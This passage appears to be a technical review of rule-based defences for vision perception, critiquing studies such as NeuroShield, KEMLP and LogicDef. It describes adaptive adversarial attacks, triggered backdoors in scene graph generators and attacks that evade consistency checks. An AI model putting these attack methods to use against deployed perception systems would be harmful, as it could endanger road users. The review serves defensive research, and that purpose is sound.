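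Comparing scene graphs from two sensors can reveal an attack that changes an object's apparent position. A general-purpose vision model builds one graph from the camera image, and geometric rules build another from the LiDAR data. In a simulated scene, the graphs showed different relations between a van and a truck after the attack moved the van. Hallyburton and Pajic describe this as early work and a feasibility study. They present one scene in detail, which shows that the method can expose such an attack but not how reliably. The comparison also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the data from both sensors consistently.

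CADAR is more developed, with a complete prototype and a systematic test, but neither study tested its method against an attacker who tries to make the graphs match.

### Training a network with rules

A system can also use rules only during training. The finished network then outputs labels without a separate step that corrects or rejects them. NeuroShield, by Sarvestani and colleagues, applies this idea to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 types of sign. Another system, described in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), learns rules by inductive logic programming and then turns them into training penalties for the same signs.

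NeuroShield's network computes 512 features from each image. One part of the network uses them to predict the type of sign, and other parts use them to predict attributes such as shape, colour and icon. A table lists the correct attributes of every sign. A stop sign, for example, is red and octagonal with a "STOP" icon.

The researchers first penalised each mismatched attribute separately, but this had little effect on robustness. They then introduced a joint rule loss, which considers all the attributes together. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

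L_joint = −log T, where T = min( Πⱼ pⱼ^wⱼ / p_class , 1 )

Here p_class is the probability of the predicted sign, pⱼ is the probability of the attribute this sign should have, and Π means the terms are multiplied. The weights wⱼ change during training so that attributes the network often gets wrong count more.

Suppose the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, "octagon" 0.9, "red" 0.8 and the "STOP" icon 0.5. With all weights equal to 1, the product of the attribute probabilities is 0.36, so T is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 and the loss is about 0.92. If the probability of "stop sign" fell to 0.3, T would reach its maximum of 1 and the loss would be zero. The network can therefore reduce the loss either by recognising the attributes better or by becoming less confident about the sign. It also minimises the ordinary classification error, which discourages it from lowering its confidence.

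A further term, the semantic loss, encourages the network to spread its confidence over all signs with the same listed attributes. Sarvestani and colleagues give speed limit signs as an example. The loss makes errors easier to understand, but it does not help the network tell a limit of 30 from a limit of 80.

NeuroShield reached its best results by combining these losses with adversarial training. The researchers used two attacks with a limit of 8/255: projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes only one step along the gradient. The table gives accuracy in percent:

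| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Rules, no attacked images | 97.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| FGSM images only | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.4 | 46.7 | 34.1 |
| FGSM and clean images, with rules | 98.2 | 63.1 | 42.68 |
| PGD images only | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.65 |
| PGD and clean images | 7.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| PGD and clean images, with rules | 98.5 | 65.75 | 56.0 |

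The reported gains over adversarial training are 18.1 percentage points under FGSM (63.1% versus 45.0%) and 17.35 points under PGD (56.0% versus 38.65%). Rules without adversarial training made the network less accurate under PGD than ordinary training did.

The 17.35-point gain relies on a faulty comparison. The network trained only on PGD images labelled 4.5% of unaltered images correctly but 38.65% of attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst permitted attack cannot exceed accuracy without one. Either the training or the measurement must have gone wrong. Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong attacks distorted what the network learned about clean images, but adversarial training does not normally have this effect. In a 2021 study of 12 types of traffic sign, a network adversarially trained with the same attack limit labelled 93.7%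 of unaltered images correctly.

The networks trained on FGSM and clean images are a fairer comparison, because NeuroShield also trains on both. Compared with them, the rules added 16.4 points under FGSM but only 8.6 under PGD.

### Logic or extra labels

NeuroShield's network also received information about attributes that the comparison networks did not. The gain may come from this extra information instead of the logic. When the network predicts the correct sign and T is below 1, the joint rule loss can be rewritten as:

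L_joint = −Σⱼ wⱼ log pⱼ + log p_class

In these cases, the first term of the rule loss is the standard loss for training a network to predict attributes, with a weight for each attribute, and can be obtained without logic. The second term penalises the network's confidence in the sign.

Sarvestani and colleagues did not test a network that learned the attributes without the rule loss, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Assigning attributes to signs at random would be another useful test. If robustness still improved, the improvement would not depend on the signs' actual shapes and colours. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the labels improve robustness. Its method, LAMDA, trains a network to match its image features to written descriptions of signs, without using attacked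 images. It was the only one of ten methods to improve robustness in every setting tested.

It is also unclear whether the network learns each attribute separately. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) points out that octagons and the word "STOP" always occur together on real traffic signs, so a network cannot learn to distinguish them. A part of the network meant to detect octagons may respond to the lettering instead. To avoid this, the paper introduces 7,227 artificial signs, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

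Some signs would be easy to confuse even with perfectly learned attributes. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes GTSRB signs by their colour, shape, symbol and text, and finds that some types differ in only one of these. An attacker who changes that attribute gets a consistent description of a different sign.

NeuroShield is easier to test because its rules play no part in choosing the final label, so an ordinary gradient attack on the classifier targets the complete defence. But the paper uses only two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, which is not a thorough evaluation, and it does not give the number of PGD steps. The FGSM results are especially weak evidence, since a version of NeuroShield trained on FGSM images with a much larger limit of 0.5 scored 74% under FGSM but 25% under PGD. A better test would run PGD with many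 steps and several random starting points, and add attacks that do not use the gradient. If users rely on the predicted attributes to check the label, the attacker should also try to change both together.

### Combining a classifier with attribute models

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, KEMLP, that keeps its attribute models separate from its main classifier and combines their outputs for each new image. KEMLP uses a factor graph, a probabilistic model in which each rule or classifier raises the score of the outcomes consistent with it.

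KEMLP has two types of rule. A permissive rule states that an attribute is sufficient for a label. For example, a sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign. A preventative rule states that an attribute is necessary, such as that every stop sign is octagonal. Let o be 1 if the system outputs "stop sign" and 0 if it does not. Let s₀ be the main classifier's answer, sᵢ the answers of models for permissive rules, and sⱼ those of models for preventative rules. Then:

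P(o) ∝ exp( b_o + w₀·1(o = s₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ·1(sᵢ → o) + Σⱼ wⱼ·1(o → sⱼ) )

The arrow means "if … then", and 1(·) is 1 for a true statement, as before. The constant b_o accounts for how common stop signs are. KEMLP learns the weights w from examples, including attacked ones, so it gives less weight to models that are often wrong under attack.

Suppose an attack makes the main classifier mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign. A shape model finds no octagon, and a text model does not find the word "STOP". With invented weights of 1.5 for the classifier and 2 for each rule, and with b_o equal to zero, the scores are:

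| Component | Score for "stop sign" | Score for "not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Main classifier outputs "stop sign" | 1.5 | 0 |
| Text model finds no "STOP" | 2 | 2 |
| Shape model finds no octagon | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4 |

The probability of "stop sign" is e³·⁵ / (e³·⁵ + e⁴), or about 38%, so KEMLP rejects the label. The missing octagon causes the rejection, and the missing word has no effect because the permissive rule applies only to signs that contain the word.

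If the attacker also fools the shape model into finding an octagon, the total for "stop sign" rises to 5.5 and its probability to 82%, so with these weights, fooling one additional model is enough for the attack to succeed.

When the main classifier misses a real stop sign, detecting its octagonal shape does not raise the probability of "stop sign", because the rule treats that shape as necessary but not sufficient. If the text model detects "STOP", however, the totals are 4 for "stop sign" and 3.5 against, so KEMLP restores the correct label.

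Gürel and colleagues proved a condition under which the additional models are certain to help. They measure success by a weighted average of accuracy on clean and attacked images. For a permissive model, the truth rate is the share of stop signs on which it detects the attribute, and the false rate is the share of other signs on which it does. For a preventative model, the truth rate is the share of other signs on which it reports the attribute missing, and the false rate is the share of stop signs on which it does. With n models of each type, let:

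γ = [ a − ½ + (sum of truth rates for one type) − (sum of false rates for the other type) ] / (n + 1)

Here a is the main classifier's accuracy on the images in question, and γ uses whichever assignment of the two types gives the smaller value. KEMLP is more accurate than the main classifier alone if, for both clean and attacked images:

γ > √[ 4/(n + 1) × log( 1/(1 − A) ) ]

where A is the main classifier's weighted average accuracy.

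If a classifier has 100% accuracy on clean images and 5% on attacked ones, and the two kinds of image are equally common, A is 0.525. Suppose every additional model has a truth rate of 0.9 and a false rate of 0.1, even under attack. With six models of each type, γ on attacked images is 0.62, which is below the required 0.65. With seven of each, γ rises to 0.64 and the threshold falls to 0.61, so the condition holds. The theorem would therefore require 14 fairly reliable models in this case, although fewer may help in practice.

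The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, given the true label and whether the image has been attacked. This assumption is hard to justify when an attacker is adaptive and can look for a single change that fools several models at once. A sticker across a stop sign can also disrupt both its outline and its lettering.

The experiments used 12 types of German traffic sign and, for some tests, American stop signs. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for an undefended classifier and for one with adversarial training for a limit of 8/255:

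| Test | Undefended | Undefended, with KEMLP | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| Physical attacks on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 90.0 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 43.1 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 32/255 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Adversarial fog, stronger setting | 34.2 | 62.8 | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Adversarial JPEG distortion, stronger setting | 27.0 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 68.7 |
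| Changed contrast, no attacker | 57.6 | 72.4 | 32.0 | 66.7 |

KEMLP improved accuracy against every attack shown. Adversarial training helped mainly against the kind of pixel changes used in training, and it made the network less accurate in fog. Every accuracy in the physical test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests the test used only about 40 images.

All the gradient-based attacks in the table targeted only the main classifier. That classifier is the whole defence in the network with adversarial training, but KEMLP also uses additional models, which these attacks did not target. The identical scores of 71.8% at 8/255 are therefore weaker evidence of robustness for KEMLP than for the other network. Gürel and colleagues also attacked the whole KEMLP system indirectly, by training a copy to imitate it and attacking the copy. Such attacks are often weaker than direct ones, as Mądry and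 colleagues showed on CIFAR-10.

The paper's tables also differ in the share of attacked images assumed when KEMLP learns its weights, which is 0.4 for physical attacks, 0.8 for pixel changes and 0.2 for changes such as contrast. Anyone deploying the system would have to choose one value without knowing what it will face. The researchers also tried a fixed value of 0.5 against 46 attacks and found consistent improvements, and this test is more relevant to real use. Later systems of this type add certificates.

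### A stop-sign detector built from learned rules

Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023), in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, removed the main neural classifier altogether. Their program uses standard image-processing tools to extract a sign's colours, shape, words and numbers, then applies a rule learned by inductive logic programming. One learning system needed only one stop sign and one other sign to find the rule, and another needed eight of each. Both arrived at the same result:

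StopSign(X) ← HasWord(X, W) ∧ CloselyMatches(W, "stop")

The rule was 100% accurate on ordinary test images and on four sets of attacked stop signs. Some signs had stickers or graffiti-like patterns, and others had stains designed to look natural. A neural classifier scored between 0% and 66.6% on the attacked sets. Chaghazardi and colleagues describe their detector as "fully robust against adversarial attacks".

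The experiment does not support this claim. The attackers designed these images to fool neural sign classifiers, not the detector's text reader, EasyOCR. EasyOCR also uses neural networks, so attackers can search for changes that make it misread a word. The test sets also appear small, since one of the neural classifier's scores, 6.6%, corresponds to one image in 15. Because the attacked sets contained only stop signs, a program that labelled everything "stop sign" would also have scored 100% on them.

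Because the learned rule is easy to read, its weakness is easy to see. It ignores colour and shape, although the program had information about both. A word closely matches "stop" if it shares at least three letters with it, so covering two letters could hide a stop sign from the program, even though a driver would still recognise the red octagon. A sticker with the word "STOP" could also make the program mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign, and the program might make the same mistake with a bus stop sign that has no sticker.

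## Attacks on the scene graph itself

LogicDef corrects a label with evidence from a scene graph, but neural networks produce most of that graph, and an attacker may be able to mislead those networks too. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by treating the graph as background that an attack may affect but that "is not adversarially targeted".

### What LogicDef assumes about the attacker

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who places one patch on one object and tries to change only that object's label. The system receives the correct bounding boxes, so the attacker cannot hide an object or add a false one. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on object detectors because these can change the whole graph.

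In *HiKER-SGG*, Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues criticise LogicDef for assuming that the patch is on a single object, that this object is known to be under attack, and that the relations stay the same. The criticism about relations applies only to the annotated setting, since Graph R-CNN predicts relations from the attacked picture. LogicDef also doesn't need to know which object is under attack, because its correction formula can run on every object. But the experiment covered only attacks on one object at a time, so it provides no evidence about simultaneous attacks, such as one patch on the train and another beside the tracks.

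### How a changed relation changes the label

The earlier invented example, in which a door supports "bus" (0.5) and "train" (0.3) and tracks support "train" (0.9), shows how much can depend on one relation. Suppose the attacked classifier considers "building" as likely as "train", and the rules include the one that labels an object "building" if a window is "of" it (0.85). The table shows the total confidence for each label:

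| Relations in the graph | Train | Bus | Building | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train has door, has window, is on tracks | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | train |
| "On" becomes "near" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | bus |
| "On" becomes "near", and "window of train" replaces "train has window" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | building |
| No relations | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat |

In the second row, changing one relation stops the tracks rule from applying, and the defended model outputs "bus", as it did when a platform hid the tracks. A train on tracks is also near them, so a person might not count the changed relation as an error.

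The third row also changes "train has window" to "window of train", which means the same thing to a human reader. LogicDef treats the two as different relations, and the second triggers the building rule. This change alone would not alter the final label, because "train" would still have a total of 1.2. But once the tracks rule no longer fires, the change makes "building" almost certain.

A wrong label on a nearby object, such as "street" for the tracks, stops the rule from applying in the same way. An adaptive attacker could therefore target the labels of nearby objects, the relations between them, or the filter that removes unlikely labels before the rules apply. A deployed system would have to find the boxes itself, so the attacker could also target its object detector.

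### How far a patch can reach

Yang and colleagues argue that a small patch leaves most of the image unchanged. This argument holds exactly for some object labels. LogicDef's classifier receives each object as a separate crop, so a door keeps its label if no part of the patch falls inside the door's bounding box.

Generated relations don't have this protection, because Graph R-CNN predicts a relation from the smallest box that contains both objects. For any relation involving the train, this box includes the patch. Every rule for the train starts with such a relation, so the argument fails at the first step, however far away the tracks are. The argument is stronger for later steps of a path, such as "tracks near platform", where the box may exclude the patch.

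Even these later relations are not isolated. Yang, Lu and colleagues designed Graph R-CNN to pass information directly between all objects in the picture, and then from the objects to their relations, so a patch on the train can in principle influence the relation between the tracks and the platform. Removing this exchange would limit what the patch can affect but make the generator much worse. On clean images with the true object locations, recall among the fifty most confident predictions was 54.2% with the exchange and 34.5% without it.

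Wrong labels can mislead the step that discards object pairs unlikely to be related, but this step matters less in LogicDef's setting, where a picture typically has fewer than 25 objects. When Graph R-CNN finds the objects itself, it considers 64 candidates and has to discard most of the 4,032 ordered pairs they form.

The reply is sound if the attacker is limited to a patch and the relations come from a source the attacker cannot influence, such as human annotators or possibly a second camera. If the graph is generated instead, the generator's design shows that a patch could affect the relations, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

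### Patches trained on visual relations

In *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an 80 × 80 pixel patch against a scene graph generator called Neural Motifs. They trained the patch to make the generator mislabel objects and to lower the probability of the most likely relation for every pair of objects. They placed it at random positions in many pictures, so the same patch had to work across different positions and pictures.

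They compared it with a patch made by an older method, dispersion reduction, which ignores relations. The table shows recall in percent among the fifty most confident predictions:

| What the generator receives | No patch | Dispersion reduction | Relation patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and object labels | 66.12 | 65.98 | 65.94 |
| Boxes only | 39.24 | 37.07 | 36.61 |
| Neither | 32.45 | 30.02 | 28.61 |

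When the generator received correct boxes and labels, the patch hardly changed the relations. Most of the damage therefore came from missed or mislabelled objects. This result is fairly encouraging for the use of LogicDef, which receives the boxes and uses its own classifier for the labels.

However, the attack was weak because the patch was not made for one particular picture, as the patches in the LogicDef experiment were. It was also not compared with a plain or random patch, so some of the loss may simply come from covering part of the image.

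Ma and colleagues then pasted the same patch into pictures for OFA, a model that writes captions and answers questions about images. The effect on captions was small, with CIDEr, a standard caption score, falling from 146.5 to 138.6. The older patch lowered CIDEr slightly further, to 138.2, but the relation patch did more damage on most other caption measures. For question answering, the paper gives only selected examples in which the patch misled the model about a relation, and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

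### Choosing the false relation

An attacker who wants LogicDef to output a particular label would rather choose which relations appear in the scene graph than just lower recall. Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack, in which the attacker specifies triples and alters the image to steer the generated graph towards them.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, moved the attack to training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. The attacker distributes a compromised scene graph generator, which other developers use in their own systems.

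The trigger was a small green square near the bottom-left corner of the image. Whenever it appeared, the generator was supposed to label every relation whose second object was a car as "in front of" and leave everything else unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned clean models on 530 altered images, 0.7% of the training set. Simply changing the relations in these images did not work. In one model the false relation almost never appeared, and in the other two it appeared about as often without the trigger as with it.

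They therefore added two training objectives. One moved the false relation up the generator's ranked list of triples, and the other taught the model to output it only when the trigger was present. The table shows how often the false relation appeared among the top 20, 50 or 100 triples, in percent of the targeted pairs. The last two columns also use the top 100:

| Model | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | False relation without the trigger | Recall on clean images, before and after |
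|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open vocabulary | 27.1 | 46.7 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 19.1, 18.8 |
| OvSGTR, fixed vocabulary | 18.3 | 33.1 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 39.4, 37.1 |
| RelationFormer | 45.1 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 4.7 | 29.0, 27.9 |

The open-vocabulary model can predict relations that were not in its training data. Before the attack, it recovered only 7.1% of the true relations with cars in its top 100 predictions, so it learned the planted relation far more reliably than the real ones. A developer who tested the compromised model on clean images would see almost no loss of accuracy. The backdoor also worked with an implausible relation, "lying on", and with the trigger in a random corner.

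These models combine features of the two objects with a summary of the whole image, which Chang and colleagues call the global context pathway. To test the summary's role, they ran the models on images with the trigger but replaced the summary with one computed from the clean image. The attack's success rate, after subtracting false activations, fell from 59.0% and 43.3% to zero in the two versions of OvSGTR, and from 43.8% to 1.0% in RelationFormer. This replacement helps diagnose the attack but is not a practical defence, because a defender who had the clean image would not need to repair the attacked one.

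Blocking the trigger from this pathway during training nearly eliminated the backdoor in the open-vocabulary model, but also made the model much less accurate. The fixed-vocabulary version lost accuracy while the backdoor stayed strong, and RelationFormer kept both its accuracy and the backdoor. The attack can therefore sometimes work through another route in the network.

Chang and colleagues did not test Graph R-CNN, which has no separate summary of this kind, although it exchanges information between all objects. But LogicDef also uses a pretrained generator, so anyone deploying it has to trust whoever trained the generator. A backdoor that changed "on" to "near" whenever the second object was tracks could stop the tracks rule from firing, even with a trigger far from the train. The success rates measure how often the false relation appears, not how often the true one disappears, so they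 are better evidence that an attacker can make a wrong rule fire than that an attacker can stop a correct one from firing.

### Whether relations are easier to attack than objects

LogicDef uses relations to repair object labels, which makes sense only if relations survive an attack at least as well as labels do. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) compared how well the two survive attacks on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models do not produce a list of triples as scene graph generators do, so the evidence for LogicDef is indirect.

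The attack changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. It pushed the features the model computes from the image away from their original values, without using the questions. On GQA, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 70.0% on objects and from 57.3% to 35.9% on relations. Random noise within the same limit changed either figure by less than 0.1 percentage points.

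Questions about relations may come with more crowded pictures than questions about objects, so Banerjee and Saifuddin repeated the test on 637 images that each had equal numbers of both. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on object questions and 19.3 on relation questions, a statistically significant difference.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for some of the models and benchmarks:

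| Benchmark | Model | Loss on object questions | Loss on relation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 15.7 | 21.4 |
| GQA | Gemma 4 | 8.1 | 15.5 |
| Spatial-MM | Gemma 4 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Spatial-MM | LLaVA-1.5 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| ReXVQA | MedGemma | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| ReXVQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| ReXVQA | Gemma 4 | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| MedXpertQA | LLaVA-1.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemma 4 | 11.9 | 5.3 |

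Only GQA has separate categories for objects and relations. For Spatial-MM, the researchers compared questions about one object with questions about two. The paper says LLaVA-1.5 loses more on the two-object questions, but its figures show the opposite for this attack. For the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, they compared "understanding" with "reasoning", which is a poor substitute for comparing objects with relations, and models answered the questions almost as well without seeing the image. ReXVQA, another medical benchmark, is a more serious exception because its questions separate the presence of a finding from its location.

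Even on GQA, errors about the objects could explain most of the additional loss on relation questions, so the loss does not show that relations themselves are fragile. To answer whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana, a model has to recognise both. Under attack, LLaVA-1.5 kept 82% of its accuracy on object questions. If a relation question required two independent recognitions, the model would keep about 67% (0.82²) of its accuracy on relation questions. It kept 63%. This rough calculation ignores lucky guesses, but it fits Ma and colleagues' finding that relations hardly changed when the generator already had the correct labels.

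Three versions of LLaVA-1.5 with adversarially trained image encoders (SLADE, TeCoA and FARE) were more robust on GQA questions about both objects and relations. Compared with their own accuracy on clean images, they lost at most 0.5 points more on relations than on objects. Banerjee and Saifuddin report a larger remaining gap of 5 to 7 percentage points, but they measure it as a share of the undefended model's clean accuracy. For TeCoA and FARE, much of that gap arises because the defence itself lowers accuracy on clean images.

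### Making scene graph generators more robust

Work on hardening scene graph generators has concentrated on natural damage to images. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark with 20 kinds of damage, including fog, blur, dust and sun glare. Their generator, HiKER-SGG, first chooses a broad category, such as "animal", and then a specific label within it, because a blurred cat may still be recognisable as an animal. It also uses a network of common-sense knowledge, partly from ConceptNet, while generating the graph, whereas LogicDef adds that kind of knowledge afterwards.

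When HiKER-SGG was given the correct boxes and labels, the mean recall among its fifty most confident predictions fell from 39.3% on clean images to 32.6% on damaged ones. Mean recall gives every type of relation equal weight, however rare. For the best earlier method in the comparison, it fell from 36.7% to 28.6%.

The results are much worse when the generator also has to label the objects. *Robo-SGG* (Lv, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that HiKER-SGG's mean recall then fell from 20.3% to 3.5%. The paper's addition to the generator, which makes more use of box positions, raised this to 3.7%. It assumes that natural damage leaves the layout of a scene unchanged, but an attacker who targets the object detector might move the boxes too.

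Neither paper tests a deliberate attack, and resistance to fog or blur is weak evidence of resistance to one.

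## Wrong labels that satisfy the rules

Logic rules can detect a wrong label only if it breaks one of them, so an attacker may not need to corrupt the scene graph. Suppose the graph for a street picture records that an object has wheels and a window and is on a road. If an attack changes the object's label from "car" to "truck", every rule about it still holds, because trucks also have wheels and windows and drive on roads.

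LogicDef's correction formula gives the same result numerically. Suppose the attacked classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.90 and "car" 0.05, and the firing rules support each label with a total confidence of 0.4. The formula multiplies both probabilities by e⁸, or about 3,000, so "truck" stays 18 times as likely as "car". If the rules instead favour "car" by 0.3, perhaps because cars are more common in the training photographs, "car" gains a factor of e⁶, or about 400, relative to "truck", and the defended model restores the correct label. But the model would also label a real truck "car" if it had the same graph and probabilities. The formula's inputs would be identical for both images, so no choice of weights can get both right.

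An extra rule helps only if it distinguishes the wrong label from the correct one, for example by linking trucks to cargo beds. In LogicDef, a missing cargo bed does not count against "truck". A system that rejects rule violations, like the one by Melacci and colleagues, could require every truck to have a cargo bed, but an adaptive attacker could then add a false "cargo bed" label.

### Changing related labels together

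*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* describes an attack of this kind on classifiers that give an image several labels. Its knowledge graph comes from WordNet, a database of English words, and links each label to a broader parent label. For example, "vehicle" is the parent of "wheeled vehicle", which is above "bicycle". A check flags an image if a parent label appears without any of its children. The paper's examples also treat a child without its parent as a conflict, but its two formal conditions are equivalent and cover only a parent without children.

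To remove "bicycle" without triggering the check, the attacker also has to remove "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", unless another label in the picture, such as "car", still supports them. The program starts from the target label, follows the graph down to its children and up to its parents, and lists each label that nothing else supports. Projected gradient descent then searches for a small change to the image that flips every listed label and leaves the others unchanged.

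The researchers compared this attack with three simpler ones on two photograph collections. With parent labels included, Pascal VOC has 35 labels and NUS-WIDE has 116. Each attack could change pixel values by at most 0.004, about 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results, in percent of attacked images, for a classifier called ML-GCN when the attacker targeted one label:

| Attack | VOC: removes the label | VOC: also passes the check | NUS-WIDE: removes the label | NUS-WIDE: also passes the check |
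|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target label only | 100 | 28.1 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Target label, all others held fixed | 99.1 | 5.1 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
| Target and related labels | 100 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 15.7 |
| Target and related labels, all others held fixed | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The check detected none of the successful attacks in the last row. On two other classifiers, the same attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of images, again undetected. Holding every other label fixed is a poor strategy for an attacker who ignores the graph, because it leaves "vehicle" in place after "bicycle" is removed.

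These detection rates cover only attacked images, so they do not show how often the check would flag unaltered ones. For example, a tractor correctly labelled "vehicle" would fail the check if the list had no label for tractors.

A later version, by Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, addresses a difficulty with the search. The change that flips the target labels often also disturbs the others, so the two goals pull the image in opposite directions. Let v be the direction that flips the targets, and g the gradient of the error on all other labels. The new method removes the part of v that lies along g:

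v′ = v − (gᵀv / ‖g‖²) g

A small step along v′ leaves the total error on the other labels almost unchanged. With a limit of 0.01, the attack on ML-GCN removed one label and kept the output consistent on 99.4% of Pascal VOC images and 95.8% of NUS-WIDE images. An attack that ignored the graph did the same on 75.5% and 43.5%, compared with 28.1% and 4.8% in the earlier paper. The larger limit and other differences in the experiments may explain the increase. A graph check may catch fewer simple attacks than the earlier results suggested.

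Mahmood and Elhamifar also tested on OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels. Their attack on a single label changed about 0.3% of the unrelated labels, or roughly 30. A denser set of rules might detect some of these side effects. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) presents reusable changes that remove a chosen combination of labels from many different images. The method is designed to keep all other labels fixed, but it doesn't use a graph, so a consistency check might still detect the attack.

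### Changing the rest of the scene

If a false label does not fit its surroundings, an attacker can change the surroundings as well. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, did this to an object detector that had a learned context check. The check summarises how each region of the image relates to the other regions and the background. For each label, a separate network learns to reconstruct the summaries of normal examples. If the reconstruction is poor, the system reports an attack. The researchers set the threshold for a poor reconstruction so that the check flagged 10% of unaltered images.

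Their attack first changes the object's label. It then works out what summary would pass the check, and adjusts the image until it produces both the false label and that summary. No pixel value may change by more than 10 out of 255. The table shows the percentage of attempts that both fooled the detector and passed the check, calculated from the two rates in the paper:

| Goal | VOC, ignoring the check | VOC, adaptive | COCO, ignoring the check | COCO, adaptive |
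|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 19 | 80 | 11 | 73 |
| Hide an object | 30 | 86 | 11 | 69 |
| Add a false object | 39 | 66 | 15 | 57 |

In one example, the attack changed a car's label to "TV monitor", and the detector also mistook part of the car park for a table. In another, a car was labelled "bicycle" and a false person appeared on top of it. The attacker did not need access to the actual system. The researchers trained their own copy on different photographs and attacked that, and 81% of the label changes on Pascal VOC also succeeded against the original system.

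Attackers did worse when they could alter only the target object's region. On Pascal VOC, their success rate fell from 80% to 59% for changing an object's label and from 66% to 33% for creating a false object. Success also tended to fall as the number of objects in the picture rose. These results give some support to LogicDef's premise that an attacker confined to one object has less control over the context. However, the 59% is not an estimate of how often patch attacks would succeed, because the attack still had to keep every pixel change small.

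Context checks based on which objects appear together have a similar weakness. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) studied a check that accepts a set of labels if every pair has appeared together in some training photograph. Suppose a picture contains a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. If an attacker changes only the crosswalk's label to "boat", the labels fail the check because of the stop sign. If the attacker also changes the stop sign's label to "water", the labels person, boat and water pass.

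The attacker lists the combinations that the check would accept, then chooses one whose label changes usually succeed on the attacker's own models. The attacker gets one attempt and no feedback. On Pascal VOC, this worked against an unfamiliar detector about as often as the earlier method in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) did with three attempts and feedback.

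### Reachability

These attacks prove that some errors satisfy the rules, but they do not measure how many such errors a given set of rules allows. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure for this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* and tested it on DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that joins a neural network to a fixed logic program.

The network computes probabilities for a set of concepts, such as the digits 0 to 9, from an image. The program combines the concept with a context, which is information from outside the image. For an image x, a context c and a possible output y, the system computes:

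P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1( K(z, c) = y )

K(z, c) is the output that the program derives from concept z and context c. DeepProbLog computes the probability of an output y by adding up the probabilities of all concepts z for which K(z, c) = y. LogicDef's rules only make labels more or less likely, whereas DeepProbLog can output only what its program derives.

The researchers used backdoor attacks in which the attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and replaced their correct answers with false ones, but could not change the context or the program. For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network with the same image-processing layers on the same data.

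The reachability of a target output t is:

R(t) = max over z of Pr_c[ K(z, c) = t ]

For each concept, this takes the share of contexts in which the program would derive t, then selects the concept with the largest share. Suppose the trigger always makes the network output the same concept. The attack then succeeds only in contexts that turn this concept into t, so even with the best concept:

targeted attack success ≤ R(t)

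Attack success comes close to the bound if the trigger reliably produces the best concept. A defender can calculate R(t) from the program and the frequency of each context, without training a model or running an attack.

### Multiplying by a known digit

In the multiplication task, the network reads a handwritten digit and the program multiplies it by a known digit. An attacker who wants the answer 0 can make the network read every image as 0, which works with any known digit. For the answer 24, the attacker could make the network read 3, 4, 6 or 8, but each reading works with only one known digit (6 works only with 4, for example), so the reachability of 24 is about one in ten. No two digits multiply to 13, so its reachability is zero.

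The next table shows the measured success of BadNet, an attack that uses a small fixed patch as its trigger:

| Target | Reachability | Success against DeepProbLog | Success against the ordinary network |
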